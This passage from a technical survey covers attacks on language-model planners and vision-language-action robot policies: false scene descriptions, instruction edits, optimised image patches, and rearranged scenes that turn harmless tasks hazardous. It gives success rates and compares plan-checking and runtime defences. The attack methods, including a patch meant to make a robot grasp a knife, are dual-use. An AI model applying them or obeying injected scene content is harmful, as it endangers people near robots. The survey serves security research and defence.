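The researchers recorded how often the plan adopted the attacker's goal and how often the final state fulfilled it. Both rates cover only the tasks that the robot completed when there was no attack. The last column of the table gives the share of corrupted plans that achieved the attacker's goal when executed.

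| Planner | Simulated system | User's task succeeds without attack | Plan adopts attacker's goal | Final state fulfils it | Corrupted plans that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 45.3% | 100.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 25.3% | 97.4% | 42.1% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 69.3% | 100.0% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 36.7% | 98.2% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
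| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 38.7% | 91.4% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 70.0% | 47.6% | 34.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 30.0% | 91.1% | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 41.3% | 100.0% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 68.7% | 100.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

In six of the nine combinations, fewer than half of the corrupted plans achieved their goal. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to missing or infeasible actions, unavailable objects, unreachable places and unmet preconditions, but do not report how often each occurred. The robots also failed at 30% to 75% of the users' own tasks, so some of the corrupted plans probably failed because the robots were generally unreliable. Such failures would become less common as planners and controllers improve.

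On average, GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal in 79% of cases, compared with 99% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 97% for Qwen-3.6-Plus. But a larger share of GPT-5.6-luna's corrupted plans worked, so the attacker achieved that goal in 46% to 48% of cases with all three models. Measuring only the plans would therefore make GPT-5.6-luna look much safer than the other two.

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attack reached its goal in at least 21% of all ProgPrompt tasks, 11% of VoxPoser tasks and 33% of AI2-THOR tasks. The denominators include tasks that the robot failed without the attack, and the percentages are lower bounds because the attack might also have worked in some of those tasks.

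Disrupting the robot more did not give the attacker more control. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgPrompt, a simpler attack that inserted a command changed the sequence of actions more than the false description did. But it reached the attacker's goal in only 32% of cases, compared with 47% for the false description.

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a physical humanoid robot. The user told it to follow a route once and return to the start. Given a false description of the scene, the robot left the route and walked toward a computer. The researchers wrote the descriptions by hand instead of generating them from a camera, so the demonstration shows that a false description can change the robot's movement, but not how false information would get into the description.

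### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Plan-checking defences examine a plan before the robot runs it. Some look for harm, some for steps that cannot work, and some for both.

RoboGuard uses a language model that the attacker cannot influence to turn general safety rules into formulas for the current scene. The formulas are written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must always, never or eventually happen. Software then compares the robot's plan with the formulas and repairs the plan if necessary. According to Li and colleagues, RoboGuard lowered the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% under worst-case attacks. On a different benchmark, RoboJailBench, it lowered the success rate of one attack from 81% to 31%, but another attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

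Lang2LTL also uses temporal logic, but to check whether a robot can satisfy a navigation command. On a four-legged robot, it correctly interpreted 52 commands, and the planner stopped on the 12 that were impossible to satisfy. This check would not stop a harmful command that the robot can carry out.

SafePlan and RuleGraph check both the request and the plan. SafePlan screens the request, then writes conditions that must hold before, during and after the actions and checks the plan against them. RuleGraph, by Taheri and colleagues, splits the instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest. A simulator rejects any step whose preconditions fail, and a language model judges whether the plan breaks a safety rule. RuleGraph writes a separate plan for each rule, then merges the plans in stages and repeats the checks after each merge.

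Taheri and colleagues compared the defences on 70 purely harmful instructions from RoboGuard's benchmark and on 97 longer instructions of their own, most of which mix harmless requests with a harmful one. A system handles an instruction correctly if it does all the harmless parts and none of the harmful ones, or refuses when the whole instruction is harmful.

| Defence | Checks | Attack succeeds, purely harmful | Handled correctly, purely harmful | Attack succeeds, mostly mixed | Handled correctly, mostly mixed |
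|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| RoboGuard | Safety | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | Both | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | Both | 0.0% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 83.5% |

When an instruction mixes harmful and legitimate tasks, RoboGuard and SafePlan stop most attacks but also block most of the legitimate tasks, because they accept or reject each instruction as a whole. One instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. SafePlan rejected both tasks, while RoboGuard accepted both because its language model had written a formula that forbade switching the oven off when it should have forbidden switching it on. With RuleGraph, the robot put the mitt on the counter and left the oven alone.

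RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate test, so its low attack success rate does not come from refusing everything. When the attacker could see each system's internal decisions, the attack success rate on the purely harmful instructions rose to 10.0% for RoboGuard and 8.6% for SafePlan but stayed at zero for RuleGraph. Zero successes in 97 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

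These rates describe plans, which a language model labelled and people verified. The simulator checks each command's preconditions and then assumes the command works as intended, so a grab never slips. Attack rates on a physical robot could be lower because some harmful plans would fail, but a harmless plan could also go wrong and cause damage.

Taheri and colleagues do not report how much time or how many model queries RuleGraph needs, but its design suggests that both could be high. With eight relevant rules and no duplicate plans, it creates eight initial plans and merges them into four, then two, then one, which makes 15 planning problems. Each allows up to seven rounds of writing and judging, so the worst case is 210 queries, not counting earlier steps or changes to the goal. Another version uses less computation by putting all the rules in a single planning problem. On the mostly mixed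 instructions, it let through 2.1% of attacks and handled 67.0% of the instructions correctly.

All these checks also depend on an accurate description of the scene. If an attacker has altered the description, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues, a plan can satisfy every rule and still be unsafe. Liu and colleagues propose tracking where each piece of information comes from and comparing it with data from other sensors, but they have not tested these defences.

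### Checking actions as the robot moves

Some defences keep checking after the robot starts. LEASH, described by Li and colleagues, reviews the task, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pouring movement. On 92 simulated tasks, with a person reviewing every run, it reduced the harm rate from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.2% to 12.7% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The rate of safe success rose for all four planners tested, so the extra checks did not reduce useful work overall.

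Fixed limits can prevent harm even when the planner accepts a harmful request. DroneServer passes a command to a drone only after validating it. In 110 simulated trials designed to make drones leave a permitted zone, the language model declined 48 commands and the server blocked the other 62, so no drone left the zone. Limits on position and speed are relatively easy to specify and enforce if the robot's position estimate is accurate. A rule against switching on a stove with food packaging on it also requires the robot to recognise the packaging.

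## Attacks that do not depend on a feasible instruction

Feasibility restricts an attacker who wants a particular final state, sets the instruction once, and does not change the scene or the policy. Many published attacks do not meet all of these conditions. Some attackers accept any failure, and others attack through the camera image or move the objects before the user gives an instruction. Feasibility can still limit these attacks, because the user's task, or the behaviour that the attacker wants to copy, may have to be feasible.

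### When any failure will do

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail doesn't need a target task, so the altered instruction doesn't have to be feasible. Requesting a mug that isn't in the scene is enough, unless the robot carries out the user's original task anyway.

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make such edits. It can change single characters, replace words or insert whole clauses, changing up to 200 characters per instruction. It learns only from the robot's behavior, without access to the policy's internals. The researchers trained three versions, with rewards for task failure, longer action sequences and broken constraints. Training used π0.5 and seven tasks from each LIBERO suite, and testing used each suite's other three tasks with π0.5 and five more policies.

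| Average over six policies | Without attack | Under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 93.9% | 73.3% | Down 20.6 percentage points |
| Actions per episode | 183.7 | 282.3 | Up 55% |
| Constraint violations per episode | 617.8 | 822.6 | Up 33% |

The paper reports all three changes as percentages, but the first is an absolute difference and the other two are relative. In relative terms, task success fell by 22%.

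Most of that drop occurred in LIBERO-Goal, where success fell from 100% to 51.1%. Success fell by 8.9 points in the Spatial and Object suites and by 15.5 in LIBERO-Long. This fits the earlier evidence that policies need the instruction mainly in LIBERO-Goal and can often rely on the image in the other suites. Each policy ran only 15 episodes per suite, so one episode changes its success rate by almost 7 points.

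The violations include collisions, exceeded joint limits, excessive force and abnormally large movements. Even without an attack, the policies averaged more than three violations per action, so a higher count does not necessarily mean the robot is dangerous. Longer episodes also leave more time for violations, which may explain part of the increase.

Edits that caused failures changed 13 characters on average, while edits that lengthened episodes changed 122. "Put the bowl on the plate" has 25 characters, so a reader would probably notice the longer edits. During training, Wu and colleagues penalised edits for the number of changed characters and editing steps, but not for changes in meaning. Some edited instructions may therefore describe a different or impossible task, which doesn't matter to an attacker who wants the robot to fail.

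Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, compared attacks on text, images and both together. Their test suite, VLA-Fool, covers one policy, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. These are some of the average failure rates:

| What the attacker changes | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Puts a misleading directive before the instruction | 41% |
| Adds random code-like text after the instruction | 82% |
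| Scatters black and white specks over the image | 85% |
| Puts an optimised patch on the robot's arm | 100% |
| Alters image and text together so that they no longer correspond | 96–100% |

The failure rates in VLA-Fool include failures that would have happened without an attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, found that OpenVLA fails without any attack in 15.3% of episodes in LIBERO-Spatial, 11.6% in Object, 20.8% in Goal and 46.3% in Long. Some of the weaker attacks in VLA-Fool therefore have no visible effect. With the misleading directive, for example, 41.5% of LIBERO-Long episodes failed, compared with 46.3% without an attack. The comparison is rough because the two studies used separate runs, but the strongest attacks clearly raise the failure rate far above normal.

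### Forcing a movement

Wang and colleagues also tested an attack they call targeted. The attacker places a patch in the camera's view, covering about 5% of the image, and optimises its pattern so that one or more of the seven numbers in each OpenVLA movement take a chosen value, which was zero in the main tests. If the number for sideways movement stays at zero, the gripper can still go forwards and down, but it never reaches a bowl to one side.

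In simulation, the patches raised the average failure rate from 23.5% to between 73.4% and 97.8%, depending on which number the patch fixed. The policy's output stayed close to the chosen value. The researchers had also optimised these patches on simulated data.

The attacker only needs the arm to make, or refrain from making, a movement that is possible in its current pose. The attack does not require a particular object in the scene or any skill from the policy. The study counts failures at the user's task and does not specify a final state for the attacker to achieve.

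The researchers also made untargeted patches, which push the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. One patch succeeded in just over 43% of trials on a physical arm, about half its success rate in a digital test.

### Commands that the arm cannot carry out

A policy sends commands to a lower-level controller, and the arm may not follow them exactly. Suppose the policy commands the gripper to move 2 centimetres forward. If a joint is near its limit or a motor is too weak, the gripper may move only 1.5 centimetres and drift to the left. If u is the commanded displacement and e the executed one, the gap between them is ‖u − e‖.

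In *ExecGap*, Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed a patch to widen this gap. Their attack deliberately exploits what is infeasible for the robot's body by steering the policy towards directions in which the arm moves badly. They estimate these directions in two ways.

The first estimate comes from the arm's geometry. The gripper's velocity ẋ depends on the joint velocities q̇ through

ẋ = J q̇,

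where the matrix J changes with the arm's pose. When the elbow is almost straight, for example, turning the joints swings the gripper up or sideways but hardly extends it any further. The singular value decomposition of J, a standard way to break a matrix down by direction, identifies the direction in which a given amount of joint movement moves the gripper least.

The second estimate uses the motors' maximum torques, which, together with the arm's mass and the pull of gravity, determine how fast the gripper can accelerate in each direction. The method finds the directions in which the gripper can accelerate least.

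The patch then minimises

λℓ_kin + (1 − λ)ℓ_dyn.

Here ℓ_kin gets smaller as the command lines up with the weak direction from the robot's geometry, and ℓ_dyn gets smaller as it lines up with the weak direction from the motors. The researchers set λ to 0.15, so ℓ_dyn counts for most of the total. The attacker needs the policy's weights, the robot's mechanical parameters and recordings of successful runs, which is far more knowledge than an attack through the text requires.

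OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0% in all four LIBERO suites, but older patches based on the work of Wang and colleagues also reduced it to zero or nearly zero. On two stronger policies, the results were again similar to those of the older patches.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Older patches | ExecGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 91% | 65–67% | 67% |
| π0 | 92% | 87% | 62–64% | 62% |

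These success rates, averaged over the four suites, show that the patch disrupts the robot, but not that poor execution is the reason. Evidence of the cause has to come from the robot's motion.

For OpenVLA in LIBERO-Spatial, the average angle between the commanded and executed directions was 15 degrees without a patch, 19 to 22 with the older patches and 34 with ExecGap. In LIBERO-Goal, the angle with ExecGap was less than 2 degrees larger than with the best older patch. Tang and colleagues also commanded movements of the same size in different directions from 400 robot states. The error averaged about 24 degrees in the weak directions and 16 in random ones. However, it was 22 degrees when they commanded the opposite of the demonstrator's movement, so most of the effect may not be specific to weak directions.

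The change in distance is harder to interpret than the change in direction, so it is weaker evidence. Even without an attack, OpenVLA's arm covered only about 2% of the commanded distance at each step, yet OpenVLA still completed 86% of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Either such a shortfall is normal for this controller or the two distances are not really comparable. In LIBERO-Goal, the arm covered a larger share of the commanded distance with the ExecGap patch than without it.

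The patch also worked on physical robots without further optimisation. On two arms, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 64% to 28% and from 74% to 36%. π0's fell from 86% to 48% on the second arm. Each rate comes from 50 trials. The only baseline was no patch, so these tests don't show how much of the loss came from commands that the arm executed badly and how much came from commands that were wrong.

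### A chosen behaviour through the image

An attacker can cause a particular outcome through the camera, without changing the user's instruction. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on policies that produce intermediate reasoning before they move. GraspVLA marks the target object with a box, MolmoAct sketches a path for the gripper, and InstructVLA writes the next subtask.

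GraspVLA's movements follow this reasoning almost completely. When the researchers combined the reasoning for one object with an instruction for another, the robot completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the instructed task. In the other two policies, the reasoning and the instruction had roughly equal influence.

In the attack, a patch lies on the table, perhaps disguised as a tablecloth. Leaving out the terms for camouflage, the attacker chooses its pattern to minimise

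−Σ log P(r*_t | r*_1…r*_{t−1}, õ, τ) + λL_action.

The sequence r* is the reasoning the attacker wants, õ is the image with the patch, and τ is the user's unchanged instruction. L_action measures how far the robot's movements are from the ones the attacker wants.

The researchers used the policy itself to generate the target reasoning and movements. For a scene with an orange and a Coca-Cola can, they told the robot to pick up the can and recorded the policy's reasoning and movements. They then searched for a patch that would make the policy produce the same output when the user asked for the orange.

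The attack therefore needs a behaviour that the policy can already produce in that kind of scene, much like the redirection through altered text described earlier. GraspVLA's developers built it only for grasping. A patch can change which object the robot picks up, but this method has no recording of pouring or stacking to copy.

The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task. The researchers optimised one patch per task on 25 arrangements of the objects and then tested it on 10 new ones.

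| Policy | Random noise | Patch aimed only at movements | TRAP | TRAP, new arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | 1.0% | 9.7% | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| InstructVLA | 3.4% | 6.8% | 33.7% | 31.6% |
| GraspVLA | 0.3% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |

TRAP succeeded 52.5% of the time on average, and 51.6% on new object arrangements, so the patches do not depend on the objects' exact positions. Targeting the movements alone achieved little. Targeting the reasoning alone worked nearly as well as the full method for MolmoAct and GraspVLA, but succeeded only 4.0% of the time for InstructVLA, which generated the attacker's subtask and then often repeated the same movement.

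Disrupting MolmoAct took a smaller patch than controlling it. With a patch covering 1.9% of the image, the robot mostly did what the user asked. At 2.6% it hardly moved, and only larger patches made it pursue the attacker's goal.

In the physical tests, the user asked a robot running GraspVLA for a carrot, and the attacker tried to make it pick up a knife instead. With a flat, uncovered patch, the robot picked up the knife in 5 of 15 trials, although the patch altered at least one reasoning step in 13 of them. With a larger patch serving as a tablecloth, it picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials, or 17 of 50 when the researchers made the pattern look more natural.

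Attacks are much less successful without access to the exact model. When Huang and colleagues used a patch on a differently trained version of MolmoAct, the patch's success rate fell from 48% to 18%. Between two variants of InstructVLA, the rate fell from 33% to 9%.

### When the user's request does not fit the scene

The patches described so far each work against one user request. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask needs a patch that produces the same behaviour whatever the instruction. Huang and colleagues tried to make such patches with two sets of four instructions for each policy, one referring to objects in the scene and the other mostly to things that were not there, such as a box.

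| Policy | Instruction fits the scene | Instruction does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | 0.7% | 35.7% |
| InstructVLA | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| GraspVLA | 6.0% | 21.0% |

The attack works much better when the user asks for something infeasible, probably because a feasible instruction gives the policy a real target that competes with the patch. Without one, policies tend to move anyway, and the patch may then determine where they go. The exact differences are uncertain because each set has only four instructions, and some in the second set are vague rather than impossible. But the direction is the same for all three policies.

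A feasible user instruction thus offers some protection against a general-purpose patch, but less against one made for that particular request. On MolmoAct's most vulnerable task, rewording the request barely changed the attack's success rate (72.0% with the original wording and 70.6% with paraphrases). For InstructVLA, paraphrases reduced the success rate from 67.4% to 25.1%.

Because these policies output their reasoning before they act, a separate program can compare that reasoning with the instruction. For GraspVLA, an object detector finds the object the user named, and the program checks whether the policy's box is around it. Such checks caught 87% to 93% of the attacks, depending on the policy, and took at most about 0.2 seconds. They also raised false alarms in 13% to 23% of normal cases, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would often stop without cause. An attacker might try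 to avoid detection by leaving the reasoning intact and altering only the movements, but patches that did this rarely achieved the attacker's outcome.

### Ordinary instructions in a rearranged scene

One of the ten demonstrated tasks in LIBERO-Goal is to push the plate to the front of the stove. If somebody stands the wine bottle on the plate before the user gives this instruction, the usual push may topple the bottle. The instruction is harmless and feasible, the robot does what it learned to do, and LIBERO would still count the episode as a success.

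Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, studied this kind of attack. The attacker may rearrange objects that are already in the scene, but cannot add any, change the instruction or touch the robot's software and cameras. If Y is the outcome for policy π with instruction τ in scene E, and h is 1 for a hazardous outcome and 0 otherwise, the attack succeeds when

h(Y(π, τ, E_safe)) = 0 and h(Y(π, τ, E_trap)) = 1.

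Each test case has three versions of one scene. In the safe version, the robot can do the task without harm. In the trap version, a changed spatial relation makes the same action dangerous. For example, the object the robot should remove now supports something heavy. In the control version, the heavy object stands beside the support at the same distance, which looks just as unusual but is harmless. Researchers can use the control to tell whether a policy reacts to the danger or only to an unfamiliar picture.

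To build these scenes, the researchers wrote rules that match actions with relations that could make them dangerous, such as "pull" with "supports another object". A simulator then places the objects so that the trap scene looks similar to the safe one and the robot can see its target in both. Each set of three scenes has to pass three checks:

1. The simulation runs for 30 seconds with the robot still, and the trap must not go off by itself.
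2. The simulated robot performs the intended action in all three scenes. It must cause the hazard in the trap scene and complete the task safely in the other two.
3. Five volunteers look at the scene, and all five must find it plausible.

The resulting benchmark has 143 scene templates. The hazards include removing a support, hitting something in the arm's path, dropping an object after a shallow grasp, and heating the wrong material in a microwave.

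The researchers tested four VLA policies and a simpler policy trained by imitation, and these five caused the hazard in 83.4% of cases on average. When two models that also predict future images were included, the seven completed the task in 85.9% of safe scenes and triggered 83.6% of the traps. Their actions in safe and trapped scenes matched 86.1% of the time. Models asked to predict the consequences of an action scored close to chance, although people could recognise the hazards in a sample of the scenes.

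### Why skill at the harmless task carries the harm

The two rates, 85.9% and 83.6%, are close, which makes sense because the second check ensures that the normal way of doing the task sets off the trap. A policy that doesn't notice the danger should therefore trigger the trap about as often as it can do the task. A policy that can't push the plate would be less likely to topple the bottle in this way. The attack requires no robot skill beyond the one the user is asking for, and a more competent robot causes the harm more reliably.

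This attack gives the attacker less choice, because the harm has to be a side effect of something the user will ask for. The attacker must guess the request or wait for it. The policy must also still be able to do the user's task after the rearrangement. In the tests described earlier, many policies reached for an object's old position after somebody had moved it, so a trap that moves the target too far might make the robot miss.

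That weakness suggests another attack through the scene. An attacker who put a knife where the carrot usually lies might get such a robot to pick up the knife when the user asks for the carrot, without using a patch or altering the instruction. The earlier tests did not involve an attacker, and the learned grasp would have to suit the knife. But the attacker would be choosing the outcome, and the policy would not need to have learned anything about knives.

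Filtering the text cannot stop these attacks, because nothing is wrong with the text. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict, from the scene and a proposed action, whether the result would be hazardous. If it predicts a hazard, the system blocks the action and plans again. In simulation, this lowered the rate at which the action policies triggered traps by an average of 76.3 percentage points, to roughly 7%, while success in safe scenes stayed above 77%. On physical robots, the reduction was 62.9 points. The defence also worked on templates the researchers had kept out of its training data.

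The timing of the check is less clear. The paper describes the check in one place as finishing before any irreversible action, but in another as running while the robot moves and blocking only the next action. Blocking the next action would be too late if the robot had already pulled a support away.

### The feasibility that each goal requires

The table uses the four levels defined earlier (presence, physical possibility, body and competence) and includes the text and training-data attacks from previous sections for comparison.

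| Attacker's goal | What the attacker controls | Feasibility required |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure or delay | The instruction or the image | None for the altered instruction, though the robot must normally be able to do the user's task |
| Poorly executed motion | A patch in view | None for a target task; the attack exploits the limits of the robot's body |
| A particular movement | The instruction or a patch in view | Body: the arm can make the movement from its current pose |
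| A particular final state | The instruction, set once | All four levels for the attacker's task |
| A particular final state | The instruction, changed during the episode | Presence, physical possibility and body, plus competence at each part of the task |
| A particular final state | A patch in view | All four levels for the attacker's task, since the patch reproduces behaviour the policy already has |
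| A particular final state | The training data | Presence, physical possibility and body; the poisoned data can supply the competence |
| Harm as a side effect of the user's task | The positions of the objects | All four levels for the user's task, and a scene in which the harm is physically possible |
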